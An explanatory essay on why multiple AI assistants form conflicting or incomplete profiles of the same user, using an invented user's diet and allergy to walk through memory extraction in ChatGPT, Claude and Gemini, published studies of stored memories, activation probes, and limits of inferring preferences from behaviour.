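# When Several AI Assistants Form Conflicting Models of the Same User

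## What a user model is and when two of them conflict

A user model, or profile, is everything an AI assistant stores or infers about a person and uses to shape its answers and actions. With a user model, the assistant doesn't have to start from scratch in every conversation. It can skip what the person already understands, write in the style they like, or book a table without asking again what they eat. Many people now use several assistants, and each builds its model from the part of the person's life it handles. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), which the Global Memory Workshop produced after a two-day meeting at Stanford, describes the result as a set of silos in which each system keeps its own partial picture of the person and shares little of it with the others.

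Mara, an invented user, has a work assistant, a restaurant-booking assistant and an AI fitness coach. She eats vegetarian food when out with colleagues, and the first two assistants have recorded "vegetarian", though she never told either of them that she was. At home she eats chicken and fish, and she logs those meals with the coach, which has recorded "eats chicken and fish". She also told the coach about her nut allergy when she signed up, but the other two assistants have no record of it.

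### What a profile contains

In 1988, Wahlster's *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* defined a user model as a knowledge source containing explicit assumptions about every aspect of the user that may matter for how the system conducts a dialogue. By this definition, a staff database that looks up Mr Jones's bonus when he asks for it has data about its user but no user model. Kass and Finin's *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, from the same year, began with a wider definition that covered any knowledge about the user, "either explicitly or implicitly encoded", that the system uses to improve the interaction. Kass and Finin acknowledged that this definition gives almost every program a user model, even a FORTRAN compiler, whose designers built in assumptions about programmers, so they limited their paper to explicit models. The wider definition is more useful for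 comparing assistants, because an assistant can act on a view of a person that is not stored as text.

Wahlster also separated the user model from the record of the conversation. In his example, a student tells a tutoring program that San Francisco is the capital of California. After the program corrects the mistake, the record has to keep the wrong answer, but the user model has to drop the belief. Likewise, if a user says "I don't want to travel with my kids" and two lines later says the opposite, the transcript can keep both statements, but the user model cannot hold both as current wishes. Wahlster therefore made consistency one of the tasks of the component that maintains the user model. That component covers a single system, and nothing comparable keeps user models consistent across three assistants from three companies.

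Kass and Finin listed the contents of a user model as goals and plans, capabilities, attitudes (including preferences), and knowledge or belief. *User Model Interoperability*, a survey by Carmagnola, Cena and Gena of how adaptive systems exchange such data, gives a similar list and adds behaviour. Some further terms help with assistants that learn from conversation. A declared fact is something the user said about themselves, like Mara's allergy. An inferred preference is something the assistant concluded, without being told, that the user wants or likes, like Mara's vegetarianism. Profiles also hold traits, which are lasting characteristics such as impatience with long explanations; goals, such as running a half-marathon in spring; and standing instructions, which are rules the user has set for the assistant ("always use metric units").

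Real profiles often record what people want. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users. Each entry is one stored statement about the user. Of these entries, 52% described the person's mental life. Within that group, 73% recorded desires (including preferences and aspirations), 16% recorded intentions and 14% recorded emotions. Some entries stay true for less time than others, which can lead to conflicts between assistants. "Lonely at times" may be true in March and false in May, and an assistant that first talks to the person in May will record something else.

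Dash and colleagues also found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. They detected requests by searching messages for words such as "remember" and "save", which misses requests phrased in other ways, so the true share may be slightly lower. Some entries go beyond anything the user said. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but in the profile it is worded like a fact the user declared. This is why the Global Memory Workshop wants memory systems to keep what users declare strictly separate from what models infer. Mara's "vegetarian" entry was also an inference worded like a declared fact.

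### Conflicts and gaps

Two user models conflict when they give incompatible values for the same attribute of the same person. If one model has information that the other lacks, and nothing contradicts it, the difference is a gap. Mara's three profiles differ in both ways.

| Attribute | Work assistant | Booking assistant | Fitness coach | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | vegetarian | vegetarian | eats chicken and fish | conflict |
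| Nut allergy | no entry | no entry | allergic | gap |

The distinction comes from database research. Dong and Naumann illustrate it in *Data Fusion* with five sources that list where five well-known researchers work. For one researcher, Stonebraker, three sources give MIT, one gives Berkeley and one has an empty field. Dong and Naumann call the mismatch between MIT and Berkeley a contradiction and the one between MIT and the empty field an uncertainty, and they count both as data conflicts. For user models, it seems better to reserve "conflict" for contradictions, because the remedies differ. Supplying the missing entry fills a gap, but two assistants can still contradict each other after sharing everything they hold.

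An empty field can still cause harm, however. The booking assistant has to send the restaurant a request even without an allergy entry, and it leaves out any allergy warning, just as it would if Mara had told it she had no allergies.

Two entries must also concern the same attribute before they can be called a conflict. Carmagnola and colleagues distinguish conflicts of value, as when system A rates Mary's interest in art as low and system B rates it as high, from conflicts in the data model, where the systems organise or name things differently. Two systems may use the same word for different concepts, or one may use a single broad concept where the other uses several narrower ones. If the makers of one assistant count people who eat fish as vegetarians, then "vegetarian" and "eats fish" are compatible, and the only remaining conflict in Mara's profiles is about the chicken.

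### A compact notation

Assistant i sees evidence Eᵢ: the conversations, forms, logs and calendar entries that reach it. It applies an inference rule Rᵢ, which stands for every step between the raw evidence and a view of the person. For an attribute θ (diet, say) in a context c (dinner with colleagues), the outcome is a probability distribution over the possible values:

Pᵢ(θ | c) = Rᵢ(Eᵢ; θ, c)

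Personis, a framework for building user models, stores evidence as it arrives and computes a value only when a program requests one, using whichever "resolver" function suits the purpose. The same evidence about a person's location can produce "room 123", "at work", or a latitude and longitude. These values differ but don't conflict, because all three can be true at once.

Let vᵢ(θ, c) be the value that assistant i stores or acts on, usually the most probable one. Models i and j conflict on θ in context c when vᵢ(θ, c) and vⱼ(θ, c) cannot both be true of the person. In a gap, assistant i has no evidence that bears on θ, so Pᵢ is the default that Rᵢ starts from.

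Whether two models conflict can depend on the context c. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the work assistant's evidence makes it 95% likely that Mara eats vegetarian food with colleagues, and the coach's evidence makes it 90% likely that she eats chicken or fish at home. These distributions are compatible because they concern different contexts. But if each assistant saves its conclusion as a single memory entry without the context, "vegetarian" also covers dinner at home and "eats chicken and fish" also covers the team lunch, so the two models conflict in every context.

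The same step discards the probability. If one assistant thinks there is a 55% chance that Mara is vegetarian and another thinks there is a 45% chance, they nearly agree, but their entries will contradict each other if each stores only the likelier value. Assistants at 99% and 60% would both store that she is vegetarian, even though their estimates are much further apart. Stored statements are therefore only a rough guide to how much two models disagree.

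Two user models can conflict even when none of their statements do. Suppose the work assistant accepts late dinners on Mara's behalf because she has seldom declined one, while the coach keeps her evenings free for sleep. Neither has an entry about evenings, but each has a tendency, perhaps stored as scores or numerical vectors. Kass and Finin set aside this kind of implicit encoding. Finding such a conflict requires giving both assistants the same request and comparing what they do. Any difference may also arise because the assistants run on different language models or follow different instructions from their makers. If they still act differently after someone has emptied both profiles, the profiles were at most part of the reason.

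### Three kinds of apparent conflict

When two profiles of the same user contradict each other, often neither is wrong. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present TANGLE, a benchmark that tests assistants on contradictory memories. They sort the cases by what the reader of the memories does not know: the context, the stage of a changing habit, or the reliability of a source. They study contradictions inside one assistant's memory, but their definitions also apply to entries in separate profiles. The people in their cases are invented, so the cases illustrate how conflicts arise but not how common each kind is.

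**A preference that depends on context.** Each entry holds only in some contexts, the contexts do not overlap, and the entries do not name them. One of the constructed users, a wildfire firefighter named Greg, usually avoids alcohol from Sunday to Thursday and drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays. His choice depends on whether he has duty the next day, so he drinks on a Wednesday when he has Thursday off and declines on a Friday before an early equipment check. Each context has one answer, but the general question of whether Greg drinks in the evening can't be answered without knowing his schedule for the next day. Mara's diet, described above, is a conflict of this kind, and Yang and colleagues list food choices among the attributes that vary with company, bodily state and rules.

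**A behaviour that keeps changing.** Two entries can conflict because the assistants wrote them at different times. Ethan, a retired accountant, logs every expense for about three weeks, gives up, and for some six weeks only glances at his bank balance. His second attempt at detailed logging lasts two weeks and his third lasts ten days. His income and fixed expenses stay the same throughout, and switching apps makes no difference. An assistant that met Ethan while he was logging would record that he tracks every expense, and another that met him a month later would record that he prefers a weekly check. Each entry would be accurate when the assistant wrote it, but there may be no stable answer to how Ethan likes to manage his budget, only an answer for a given date.

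An ordinary change, such as a move to a new employer, is easier to handle because the newest entry is right and the old one is out of date. Dong and Naumann treat this case separately from error. The newest entry about Ethan, however, shows only which phase he was in last.

**Sources that contradict each other.** Two or more sources of evidence about the user give different values, and nobody has established which source to trust. Elena, a nurse, needs medication instructions for her daughter's daycare. A clinic record rules out ibuprofen. Elena says the paediatrician advised alternating it with another fever reducer, and she suspects the clinic mixed up two patients with similar names. The pharmacy's history shows repeated purchases of children's ibuprofen, which fits her account of using it but does not show that it is safe. A scanned daycare log has an entry about vomiting after a dose,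 in handwriting she does not recognise.

In this case there is almost certainly a single answer, because the paediatrician either did or did not approve the drug for this child, but it isn't in the records. Even if all of Elena's assistants pooled their evidence, someone would still have to ask the paediatrician.

Cases of this third kind can also contain differences that only look like contradictions. Selene, a dialysis patient in the same collection, says that Tuesday and Thursday mornings would suit her best, while a research coordinator reports that she has dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons. Her preference and her treatment schedule are different attributes, so both statements can be true. The coordinator's report does contradict Selene's own planning, which treats Mondays and Wednesdays as free of treatment. Yang and colleagues include the case because a model may combine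 the two schedules into one weekly plan that she could not follow.

A reader can rarely tell from the entries alone which kind of conflict they belong to. Someone who saw only "vegetarian" and "eats chicken and fish" could suppose that Mara's diet depends on who she is with, that she keeps starting and quitting vegetarianism, or that the coach's log includes meals she cooked for someone else. Yang and colleagues place drinking habits under both of the first two kinds.

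### What the differences cost the user

The most common problem is probably repetition. Carmagnola and colleagues cite Julita Vassileva's 2001 argument that people dislike having to train every new system with information they have already given to other systems. The burden is heavier in health care. The Global Memory Workshop notes that patients repeatedly have to restate their medications, allergies and earlier diagnoses, often while they are ill or under stress. Mara will have to mention her allergy to each new assistant and remember which ones she has told.

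The next problem is contradictory advice. The coach suggests grilled chicken after training, but the work assistant picks lentils when ordering food for the same evening. If the assistants only talk, Mara can simply choose for herself.

Assistants that act on Mara's behalf can undo each other's work. Suppose the booking assistant reserves a table for her at a vegetarian restaurant. The coach, which can access her calendar and has a protein target to meet, moves the reservation to a fish restaurant. The booking assistant checks the new menu against its "vegetarian" entry, cancels, and rebooks the first place. Each assistant is acting correctly on its own record, and they can keep changing the reservation until Mara notices the cancellation messages or a restaurant runs out of tables.

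Those messages at least show her that something is wrong, but nothing alerts her to the missing allergy entry. The booking assistant enters "vegetarian" on the reservation form, the kitchen prepares a cashew sauce, and neither the assistant nor the restaurant has any reason to ask about allergies.

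## How an assistant turns conversations into a profile

Mara's work assistant recorded her as "vegetarian" after she typed, "Get me the veggie option for Thursday's team lunch, same as usual." The steps that turned this message into the entry make up the inference rule Rᵢ in the notation above. A typical assistant with memory captures the conversation, extracts statements from it, consolidates them with what it already holds, and stores the result. When a later request arrives, it retrieves the parts that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt, the text the language model reads before it answers.

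The Darwin Agent Team's *Mi-Memory* (2026), a design for assistants that work across phones, cars and homes, treats memory as a chain of this kind, where each step can lose or distort information. If each of six steps independently kept a remark intact 95% of the time (the rate and the independence are both invented for illustration), only about 74% of remarks would reach the model undamaged. The team's memory system scored 93.6% on LoCoMo and 57.2% on PersonaMem-V2, two benchmarks with questions about long histories. These scores measure the whole chain at once, so they don't show whether a wrong answer came from a bad entry or from a failure to retrieve a good one.

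### From remark to answer

An assistant can learn only from the information it receives. The work assistant receives Mara's message and perhaps the calendar entry for the lunch, but it has no record of the chicken she cooks that evening. Users can also keep information out of memory on purpose. Temporary chats in ChatGPT, for example, add nothing to it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Even information an assistant receives may go unused if the system doesn't connect it to other information. In *Mi-Memory*'s main example, a home camera shows a child's training bag still by the door while a parent drives the child to practice. The in-car assistant can mention the bag only if the system has linked the picture to the practice in the calendar and to the car's route.

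Extraction turns the conversation into memory entries. A language model usually selects which messages to keep and writes the entries. Mara's message contains a request, a date, an occasion and a hint of a habit. The entry "Vegetarian" leaves out the first three and turns the habit into a trait, although "orders vegetarian food at team lunches" would have been only a few words longer. Extraction can also get the subject wrong. Dash and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting", apparently while writing fiction. ChatGPT stored that the person's occupation had changed to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, without marking the person as a fictional character.

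The assistant then has to combine the new entry with the old ones. The simplest method is to add it to a list, but the list can then contain contradictory entries. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example from its earlier system, which could hold both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Overwriting old entries avoids this but destroys evidence. Suppose the work assistant already had an entry from a spring business trip, "enjoyed the grilled fish in Lisbon". If "vegetarian" replaces it, the assistant loses its only sign that the new entry is too broad. A summary might blend the two into "Mara is vegetarian and liked the food in Lisbon", which reads well but hides the contradiction.

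Consolidation can also correct outdated entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, describes how the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The system can make this change because the entry includes a date. An entry like "Vegetarian" has no date, so the passing of time alone doesn't prompt a revision.

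If the entry "vegetarian" keeps a link to the Tuesday message it came from, Mara or another program can later see how thin the evidence was. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory entries stay when the user deletes the conversation that produced them, and a saved memory in ChatGPT can also stay after the user deletes its chat. Mara could therefore delete the whole conversation and leave behind a conclusion that nobody can check. Claude also gives each project its own memory space, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats, so a single product may hold several user models of Mara, and these can conflict just as models held by two companies can.

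Three weeks later, Mara asks the work assistant for a quick dinner recipe to make at home. A common way to find relevant entries is to convert the request and each stored entry into numerical vectors, then pick the entries whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the request's. The vector for "vegetarian" is close to that of almost any request about food. Because extraction removed the occasion, the assistant retrieves the entry for a dinner at home as readily as for a team lunch. Failing to retrieve a relevant entry is more dangerous. The assistant might miss "carries an adrenaline pen" when someone asks for a Thai restaurant, and would then behave as if it had never stored the entry.

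Finally, the retrieved text is added to the prompt with Mara's new request. Nothing in the prompt marks "vegetarian" as a guess, and the model suggests lentils. The effect is harder to notice when the assistant searches the web, because ChatGPT may include a remembered diet in the search query, and restaurants that don't fit it may never appear in the results. Remembered opinions can also make a model more likely to agree with the user.

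Mara cooks the lentils because they look good. If she mentions the meal, the work assistant records a second piece of evidence that she is vegetarian, even though its own earlier entry helped produce that evidence.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving a list of memories during conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads across many past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. The version released in June 2026 no longer needs the list, though users who have the option can switch back to it. Some people miss the list, including a user who wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that the saved entries had served as a "lightweight configuration layer". A background summary can paraphrase or drop a rule that such a user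 wants ChatGPT to follow exactly.

Claude used to write a summary of past conversations every 24 hours, and some Enterprise customers still have that version. It now saves individual topics during the conversation. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns on a setting for them. Mara's nut allergy would presumably count as health, so Claude would not save it under the default settings. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows her a notice from which she can turn the setting on. OpenAI warns only that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. ChatGPT could therefore save the allergy when Claude does not, even if both understood her correctly.

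Gemini can draw on the most account data, because Google also runs the user's email, calendar and search history. Users can connect these to Gemini through a feature called Personal Intelligence, which also covers insights derived from their photos. Learning from past chats is a separate setting, which Google turned on by default. According to a version of Google's privacy notice archived by ConductAtlas, Gemini uses past chats to generate "personalized insights" outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users can also save their own instructions, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes," an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. By June 2026, the voice mode, Gemini Live, had also gained access to memories of past chats (9to5Google, 2026).

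| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | a regularly updated summary, or the older list of saved memories | separate topics, written during the chat | details and preferences from chats, plus what the user asks it to save |
| Background summary | yes | for projects, and in the older Enterprise version | insights from past chats, shown as a summary |
| Other data it can use | uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail | tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer work, when it runs in the cloud; memories imported from other assistants | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history |
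| What the user can see and edit | a partial summary, open to corrections | every saved topic, open to editing and deletion | a summary by category, open to editing and deletion, with a history of changes |

Gemini's summary page is the newest of these controls. Keverenge (2026) reported in November, in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, that Google officially offered the page only to adult subscribers in the United States, but found that it also worked on a free account outside the country.

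A page that lists memories can look complete when it isn't. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it does not display individually. Mara could find nothing about food in hers and still get lentils. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact that Gemini got from a connected app, the user has to delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect the app. Google warns that Gemini could otherwise find the information again in whichever place still has it.

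The three assistants also give some indication of what they used for an answer. ChatGPT can list sources below it, Claude links to the past chats it cites, and Google says Gemini will try to refer to the connected information it used. This helps when an answer seems off, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's list may leave out factors that shaped the response, and Google says Gemini's label for saved information is occasionally wrong.

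### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

The best evidence on what extraction does in practice comes from Dash and colleagues, who studied 80 ChatGPT users. The users requested their own data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Fifty-eight were men, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. ChatGPT recorded saved memories through an internal tool called "bio", so the researchers could search for the tool's confirmations and trace each entry back to the message that triggered it. They found entries for 65 of the 80 users. In conversations that produced at least one entry, about one message in eleven triggered one.

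Dash and colleagues checked the entries against the GDPR's definitions and found personal data in 28% of them. Only 7% of the entries fell into the law's "special categories", which include health, religion and political opinions, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of participants, even though OpenAI's policy was not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the entries. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 100 by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure. The 52% figure for entries about people's mental lives is more reliable, because the human and model labels behind it agreed 93% of the time.

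The study's most reassuring number is that 84% of the entries were "directly grounded" in what users had said. The measure behind it is the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's text, averaged over all entries. The result depends heavily on how much text counts:

| Text compared with the entry | Average share of the entry's words found there |
|---|---|
| the message that triggered it | 47% |
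| plus the user's earlier messages in that conversation | 63% |
| plus earlier memory entries from that conversation | 70% |
| plus the user's past conversations and their memory entries | 84% |

Matching words are weak evidence that an entry is true. If a user once wrote "my boss is vegetarian", an assistant could wrongly record that the user is vegetarian, and the entry would still match the user's words. The widest comparison also includes ChatGPT's earlier entries, so one mistaken entry can make the next look well grounded. Dash and colleagues take the rise in the last row as a sign that old entries may influence new ones.

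A second test came closer to measuring accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from the user's full history, on a scale from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers checked a sample of 50 ratings by hand and agreed with about 94% of them. Some ratings were too low because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had not seen. Together, the two tests suggest that ChatGPT rarely invented information outright. They are less informative about entries like Mara's, where the user said something close to the entry but the entry wrongly leaves out the occasion.

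Grounding also leaves out whatever ChatGPT chose not to save. To estimate this, Dash and colleagues trained and prompted smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's extraction. They ran these models on about 13,600 messages that had either triggered an entry or contained personal data, according to GPT-4o. They then measured how much the resulting entries, Y, added to ChatGPT's own, X:

IG(Y | X) = 1 − average over y in Y of [ highest similarity between y and any x in X ]

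The imitated entries scored about 0.46 against ChatGPT's, where 0 would mean that ChatGPT already had everything in them. ChatGPT's entries scored only about 0.1 against the imitated ones. Many of these messages could have produced entries but did not, though the score doesn't measure how many of those entries would have been worth keeping. The share of entries with sensitive content also rose, from 28% to between 32% and 35%, perhaps partly because the researchers had kept mostly messages with personal data.

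To keep such content out of memory, the researchers built a tool that rewrites messages before the user sends them. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, nearly all the rewrites revealed less about the user, and the researchers judged that around nine in ten still got an equally useful answer.

All these percentages describe the saved-memories list. ChatGPT rewrites its newer summary in the background, and that summary's error rate could be higher or lower.

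### The profile that nobody writes down

Even with memory switched off, a language model can form an estimate of who is typing. As it processes a conversation, it computes internal activations, long lists of numbers that represent information from the text so far, and the estimate can be part of that information. If Mara asks about protein targets in short, technical sentences, the activations may reflect an age or level of education that she never mentioned.

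Researchers read such estimates with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts one attribute of the user. In its simplest form it computes

P(attribute | conversation) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations at one layer of the model, w and b are numbers learned from conversations in which the attribute is known, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An accurate probe shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers push h in the direction of w while the model is writing and see whether the answer changes.

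*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) used probes on an open Llama 2 chat model to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dashboard called TalkTuner displayed the estimates beside the chat as they changed. Users could also override an estimate and see how the answers changed, which helped some of them notice biased behaviour. The probes were trained on conversations in which language models played different kinds of people, so they may partly have learned stereotypes of how such people talk.

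*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models inferred users' demographic attributes from stereotypical cues in constructed conversations. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user had explicitly claimed a different identity. A model's unwritten estimate of a user can therefore conflict with what the user has stated in the same conversation. Steering the models' activations towards the stated identity with a trained probe largely corrected this.

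Reading or steering activations requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give to users of their assistants. Mara can delete "vegetarian" from a settings page, but she has no such page for what the model infers from how she writes.

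## Why the same person produces different profiles

Mara's three assistants could all work as intended and still hold different profiles of her. The notation Pᵢ(θ | c) = Rᵢ(Eᵢ; θ, c) allows for four causes. The assistants may have different evidence E, or evidence from different dates. They may apply different inference rules R to the same evidence. Mara's preferences may themselves vary with the context c, so that each assistant learns only about the setting in which she uses it. These causes can combine, as they do in the conflict over her diet. The coach sees her dinners and the work assistant sees her lunches, she eats differently at the two, and the work assistant's rule dropped the words "team lunch".

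### Different evidence and different dates

If the work assistant had been able to read the coach's meal log, it probably would not have recorded "vegetarian". Many differences between profiles presumably arise because one assistant lacks evidence that another has.

What people reveal also depends on how they are talking. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compared people's questionnaire results with the personality scores a language model drew from a guided chat with them. The two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. One suggested explanation for the difference in agreeableness is that people feel a different pressure to look good in a chat than on a form. Mara may likewise be more polite to an assistant her employer provides than to a coach that wakes her at six.

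Dates matter because people change and don't always tell every assistant. In January, Mara tells both the work assistant and the coach that she is training for a half-marathon in spring. In March she hurts her knee and tells only the coach. The work assistant keeps declining Saturday-morning meetings to protect a long run she no longer does. This is also a difference in evidence, but it has a simpler remedy, because dating each entry would show which one to use.

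In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score 1,214 Italian Facebook users on the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), using one year of posts at a time. When the same model scored the same people on two consecutive years, the scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58, where 1 means the two years ranked users identically and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Each score was an average of ten runs, so random variation in the models' output explains little of the difference. Because personality usually changes slowly, most of the difference probably reflects what people happened to post. They averaged 59 entries in the earlier year and 35 in the later one.

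### Different rules for the same evidence

Suppose all three assistants had received Mara's message about the team lunch. One might record "vegetarian", another might also record the occasion, and a third, built to store only declared facts, might record nothing. Even if all three stored the same entry, their language models might interpret it differently.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) comes closest to testing this on real products. The researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, and gave each the same scripted conversations from two invented people. The scripts worked 83 personal attributes per person into ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat histories, checked each assistant's memory page where it had one, and asked the assistant what it remembered.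 ChatGPT had kept 81% of the attributes, Replika 59%, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%.

The assistants also kept different kinds of information. Claude kept every financial attribute but no identifiers such as phone numbers. ChatGPT kept every attribute in a category of sensitive life events, while Gemini kept none of them. Some of these differences may arise because an assistant that stored an attribute but declined to reveal it would count as not having it.

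Jarin and colleagues checked whether each assistant had the right value but did not compare the wrong values, so their figures show only where an assistant lacked the right value. No published study seems to compare what several deployed assistants have stored about the same real users. How often such profiles conflict is therefore unknown.

### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

Better extraction would not remove every difference of this kind, because different wants can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose Mara's grocery account shows that she bought a carton of oat milk every Friday for ten weeks, although cow's milk is cheaper. Three assistants with access to the account could each infer a different want.

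| Reading | What Mara wants | How she decides | If her flatmate moves out | A useful suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taste | oat milk for herself | picks what she likes best | she keeps ordering it | a café that serves it |
| habit | either milk would do | repeats last week's order | she keeps ordering it | the cheaper milk |
| shopping for someone else | her flatmate to have the milk he likes | picks what he likes best | she stops | nothing about her own coffee |

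All three readings predict the same ten orders. An assistant that weighs them by how common each is among its other customers will favour one, and an assistant with different customers may favour another. New situations can help distinguish the readings. If the flatmate leaves and the orders continue, the third reading becomes unlikely. If the shop removes its reorder button, later orders may help show whether the user was ordering from habit or taste.

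Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, have studied how much such observation can reveal. They represent goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and behaviour as a policy, which gives the action the agent takes in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent always acts in the best way for its goals. Even then, many reward functions fit the same policy. A reward of zero for everything fits any policy, because no action could do better than another. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from worse alternatives. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but it is the designer's choice rather than something inferred from the data.

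People do not always act in the best way for their goals, and this makes the problem harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, added a "planner" p, which stands for all of a person's reasoning, habits and biases. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour:

p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to recover both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will do. Applied to the Friday order, their construction gives three extreme explanations:

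- Mara values both milks at 0, and her planner orders oat milk whatever the values are.
- She values oat milk at 1 and cow's milk at 0, and her planner picks the highest value.
- She values oat milk at −1 and cow's milk at 0, and her planner picks the lowest value.

In the last explanation, Mara dislikes oat milk and reliably buys what she dislikes. This is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation in which Mara has no goals may be simpler than the true one, which has to describe her tastes and biases. The argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language,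 because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

More observation doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as "people seldom spend money every week on something they dislike". A strong enough assumption about how people choose makes the mathematics more manageable. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, offers a solution for one class of problems, in which the agent's objective also rewards some randomness in its choices, but Mara may not choose that way.

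People guess each other's wants quite well, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share many normative assumptions. Language models trained on human text may have learned similar ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect constant conflict between assistants. But it means that when two assistants start from different assumptions, a longer purchase history may never show which is right. Asking Mara is usually the quickest way to find out, though the assistant still has to assume that she answers honestly and knows what she wants.

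### Stable profiles that are wrong

An assistant can reach the same conclusion about Mara every time and still be wrong about her. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) shows why. The study used 555 recorded interviews in which American adults, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, talked about their previous day and about good and bad experiences. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words. In the same session, the participants were given a ten-item personality questionnaire, which 518 of them completed. GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B then predicted their answers from the transcripts.

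The predictions correlated only weakly with what people said about themselves. The highest correlation was 0.27, for GPT-4.1 Mini on the item "tends to be lazy", which corresponds to about 7% of the variation between people. For whole traits, the highest was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make the trait scores more accurate.

The scores were nevertheless stable. The researchers ran one model, GPT-4o mini, three times on 50 of the participants, changing the order of the text each time. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, most questionnaire items scored above 0.85, though "has few artistic interests" reached only 0.61. The five traits scored between 0.81 and 1.00. These figures describe the average of three runs, so a single run would be somewhat less consistent. The main comparison used three other models. Even when scores are stable,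 applying the same rule to the same transcript again adds no information about the person. An assistant can repeatedly interpret Mara's short messages as a sign of impatience, even if she types briefly because she is on a train.

Self-reports are also imperfect, because the questionnaire has only two items per trait and people can misjudge themselves. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* cites correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between people's own reports of psychiatric symptoms and reports by others who know them. Language models that read short diaries came close, averaging 0.42. The guided chats in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* gave correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with a longer questionnaire. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) recommends wider use of such models in psychology.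 Models may do better when someone has asked the person about the things being measured, and a work assistant that mostly handles lunch orders and meetings has much less relevant information.

Newer models have not clearly fixed the problem. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on the same 518 people and again found weak and inconsistent results from prompting alone. Larger current models might do better. The results improved greatly when the team trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two training runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The transcripts evidently contain information that a model without this training does not use well. However, the interviews came from five studies with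 different questions, so some of the gain may have come from the trained model learning to recognise groups, such as the firefighters or the students, and predicting scores typical of each.

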